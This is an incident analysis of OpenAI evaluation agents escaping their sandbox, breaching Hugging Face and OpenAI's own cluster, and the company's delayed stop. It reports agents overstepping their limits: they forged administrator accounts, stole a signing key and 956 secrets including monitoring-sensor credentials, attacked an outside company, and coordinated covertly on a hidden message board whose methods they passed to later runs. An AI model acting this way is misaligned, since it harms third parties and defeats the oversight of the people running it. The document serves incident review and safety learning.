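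OpenAI hasn't explained the advice of 27 June. The responders may have considered a network scan normal for a hacking evaluation, which it often is. Messages between supposedly isolated runs are much harder to explain that way, and would justify at least a pause under the severity scheme set out earlier. A stop that day would probably have prevented the outage, and would probably have kept agents from running commands on the service two days later.

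An earlier interruption might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did interrupt the evaluations a week later and the agents still got out. On 5 July, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They preserved the service's storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. That day and the next, OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and restricted the requests they could make. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

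In the main set of transcripts that Greenblatt and two METR staff members examined, the earliest run began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet roughly three hours later. OpenAI had repaired particular flaws, but the agents could still reach the service and the service could still reach the internet, so another flaw was enough to reopen the route.

An ordinary connection test might have missed the agents' route to the internet. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, so a tester could have concluded that the route was closed. A map of which systems could contact which others would still have shown a path from the agents to the internet through a service that agents had taken over the week before.

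The number of files in the service's storage was another warning sign. One part of the storage contained about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, two weeks after the rebuild had wiped it. Agents' messages and pieces of shared files accounted for roughly 1.2 million of them. Greenblatt reports that, on an initial inspection, fewer than 5% of the rest looked like the result of ordinary package use. New entries averaged more than a million a day, so an alarm on their number could have drawn attention to the problem without anyone reading an agent's reasoning.

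California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape. A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

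The events of May and June clearly support the claim that OpenAI missed signs. It is less certain that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack on an outside company. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload had used strangers' exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face, but OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone knew this at the time. Two documents that OpenAI published on the same day differ slightly in their judgement. The technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have".

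### Five and a half hours on 19 July

Six days after Hugging Face had cut off the attack, a security tool flagged unusual activity by cloud identities associated with the package service, and this alert finally led to a stop.

| Time (UTC) | Time since alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0 h 00 min | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
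| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents gain full control of a host machine |
| 16:35 | 4 h 32 min | Agents start a privileged workload on the cluster |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account on the package service |
| 17:00 | 4 h 57 min | An agent takes over the connection points of its test target |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | Agents solve the challenge that the evaluation had set |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the runs |

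OpenAI hasn't published when a person first read the alert, linked it to the evaluation or decided to stop, so the 5 hours 34 minutes can't be divided between noticing, deciding and acting. The technical report's main text says OpenAI stopped the evaluations "shortly after investigating the initial alert", which would be accurate if the investigation took most of that time.

OpenAI describes its new escalation deadlines for alerts from its monitors of models' reasoning, and this alert came from a different kind of tool. If they also covered this alert, staff who were paged at 12:03 and couldn't clear it would have had to pause the activity by 12:33. Even if the page had taken the full 30 minutes now allowed for notification, the pause would have been due by 13:03, well before agents read the secrets.

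Responders also had to work out what to pause. The alert pointed to identities belonging to a shared service, and OpenAI only later linked the alert to the hacking evaluation. If the service had kept a separate identity for each run, responders could have found the source faster, unless the agents had already forged other identities. When responders can't find the source, it is safer to pause every run that can reach the service.

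The theft of the monitoring tool's credentials is a failure of the second test of externality, which requires a stop to have identities that the evaluated system can't use. OpenAI's timeline shows no use of those credentials, but if an agent had used them to silence a sensor or send it false readings, responders could have lost their view of the cluster during the incident.

The stop began at 17:37, but OpenAI does not say when the last run ended. The administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48 lasted until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after the stop began.

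### The response compared with the default sequence

The table compares OpenAI's actions with the default stop sequence. The start date for credential revocation comes from Willison's timeline, and the other dates come from OpenAI.

| Part of the sequence | OpenAI's action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Linked the alert to the evaluation, then to Hugging Face | 19–20 July |
| Launches | Began disabling the evaluation, then blocked it completely | 19–20 July |
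| Model requests | Reported the model family shut down, then found another checkpoint | 23–29 July |
| Egress | Denied all outbound traffic from the affected research workloads | 20 July |
| Credentials | Began revoking affected credentials | 19 July |
| Evidence | Copied the message board and preserved files that agents had stored outside | By 20 July |
| Termination | Began ending active runs, then ended six workloads that agents had created | 19–20 July |
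| Residue | Disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts | 20 July |
| Notification | Told Hugging Face, then the public | 20–21 July |

OpenAI's main departure from the default order was to start ending runs before it had closed the network and fully blocked new launches. If its dates are in UTC, OpenAI blocked outbound traffic at least six hours after the first runs began to stop. During that time, any surviving script or workload could have used the network routes that were still open, though OpenAI hasn't reported that any did.

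OpenAI learned of its role in the break-in by trying to notify a possible victim. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored in an outside account. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service. If OpenAI had waited to contact Hugging Face until it understood the incident, it would have been slower to get the evidence it needed to understand it.

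Stopping the models took much longer than stopping the evaluation. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the research model's weights and had received reports that every workload using the model's family was shut down. On 25 July it stopped all training and output involving the main research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after responders began stopping the runs, it found and shut down one more checkpoint.

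OpenAI describes that checkpoint only as low-traffic, so it may have done nothing harmful. But its discovery shows that the 23 July report covered the workloads OpenAI knew about and could not rule out others. The relevant check in the verification table is whether the inference gateway has served any requests from the stopped models. That check works only if every copy of a model has to use the gateway. An unlisted copy could run without using the gateway, so operators also need a list of where the model's weights are stored.

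### What earlier runs left for later ones

On 13 July, agents stole the package service's signing key, which the service uses to mark access tokens as genuine. They left the key, along with code for using it, in a part of the service that anyone with a connection could read without logging in. On 19 July, during a separate evaluation, agents running a different internal model found the key and code and used them to become administrators again.

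Whoever holds the signing key can make a new administrator token at any time, so the later agents didn't need to find a new flaw or have a program from the earlier runs still active. Deleting administrator accounts would not have been enough to keep them out. Testing a list of old passwords and tokens would have missed the danger because the new token would not be on the list. Responders have to replace the key and then confirm that the service refuses anything signed with the old one.

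A restart can also run code that agents left behind. In activity that began on 9 July, agents replaced the service's stored copy of a trusted test image with one they controlled. The image contained the packaged software for an evaluation target. If OpenAI had restarted a target that used the image, the target might have run the agents' code. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload used the altered copy. Even after ending every agent, an operator could trigger such code by restarting the evaluation from the same stored files.

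The research model had trained while agents had access to the earlier message board and the internet. OpenAI found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Wiping the service on 6 July erased the old messages, but the model kept its habit of looking for a channel like this. OpenAI eventually moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, which deals with that habit more reliably than cleaning the services the model had used.

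Agents can pass on methods in the same way as secrets. Late in the attack, agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could detect impostors. Greenblatt reports that a later group of agents rediscovered the message board after 13 July and began signing their messages too. Leaving the board in place therefore gave new runs a more organised way to cooperate than the first runs had.

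### What a different design might have changed

A fixed package store with no route to the internet would have closed the path that agents used on 8 July. Read-only access would have removed the message board, though agents might have found another shared place to write. The evidence for these changes is stronger than for any single software repair, because agents found several flaws in the same service between May and July. On 19 July, agents also entered OpenAI's cluster through this service. They moved from the service to the machine underneath using a publicly known flaw, so prompt updates to that machine might have stopped them at that step.

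OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on these evaluations, but it claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If the breach is dated to the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's secrets, at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have arrived before 04:38 on 10 July. That is about five hours before an agent found and shared the Hugging Face credentials that the group went on to use.

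The claim is plausible because the agents often described what they were doing in plain terms. But it concerns the attack on Hugging Face and does not establish that monitoring would have kept the agents off the internet. The claim could be true even if the page had come after the agents had been online for more than two days. Staff would also have had to respond to the page by stopping the agents, and the alert of 27 June did not lead to a stop. The new duty to pause addresses that failure, though nobody can test how staff would have applied it in July.

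The instructions and software around the models might also have mattered. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's system prompt and harness could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face would leave about seven. One agent was enough to find and share the credentials, so such a reduction would have made the attack less likely and much smaller but would not have ruled it out.

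OpenAI could also have removed the 198 tasks, out of 898 in the evaluation, that its models had never solved. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. Some were probably impossible, and agents that couldn't finish a task as intended had more reason to look for another way. Removing all the unsolved tasks would have made the test less useful for measuring progress on very hard problems, but OpenAI could have checked which tasks had solutions and removed only the broken ones.

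A faster stop on 19 July would have changed less, because the attack on Hugging Face had already ended on 13 July. If the stop had covered the right runs, it could still have prevented agents from reading the 956 secrets and taking over the host machine.

### The limits of the outside inquiry

Greenblatt and the two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August. OpenAI limited their examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the late-May sighting, the alert and stop of 19 July, and everything after that. Almost all their evidence dates from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from before the package service was wiped on 6 July.

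The agreed questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they reasoned and worked together. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the compromise extended, how well OpenAI investigated it, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. The alert of 27 June fell within the period under investigation, but the questions did not cover how well OpenAI responded to it.

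Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report did not include the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. The outside investigators, who describe the instructions in general terms, say the prompts made clear that agents should use only a specified weakness in the assigned target, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face was not following an ambiguous request.

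OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from allowing such inquiries affected some of their drafting and editing choices.

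Another weakness was that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, because many were millions of words or word fragments long. Those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught it making several mistakes and found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. They also could not question the main research model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

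Their work gives good independent support for the scale of the message board and the agents' motives during the attack. Hugging Face published its own technical account of the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* takes its account of the missed warnings from OpenAI's technical report, so it is not a separate check on them. OpenAI is still the source of almost all public evidence on the decision of 27 June, the hours between alert and stop on 19 July, and the shutdown of the last checkpoint.
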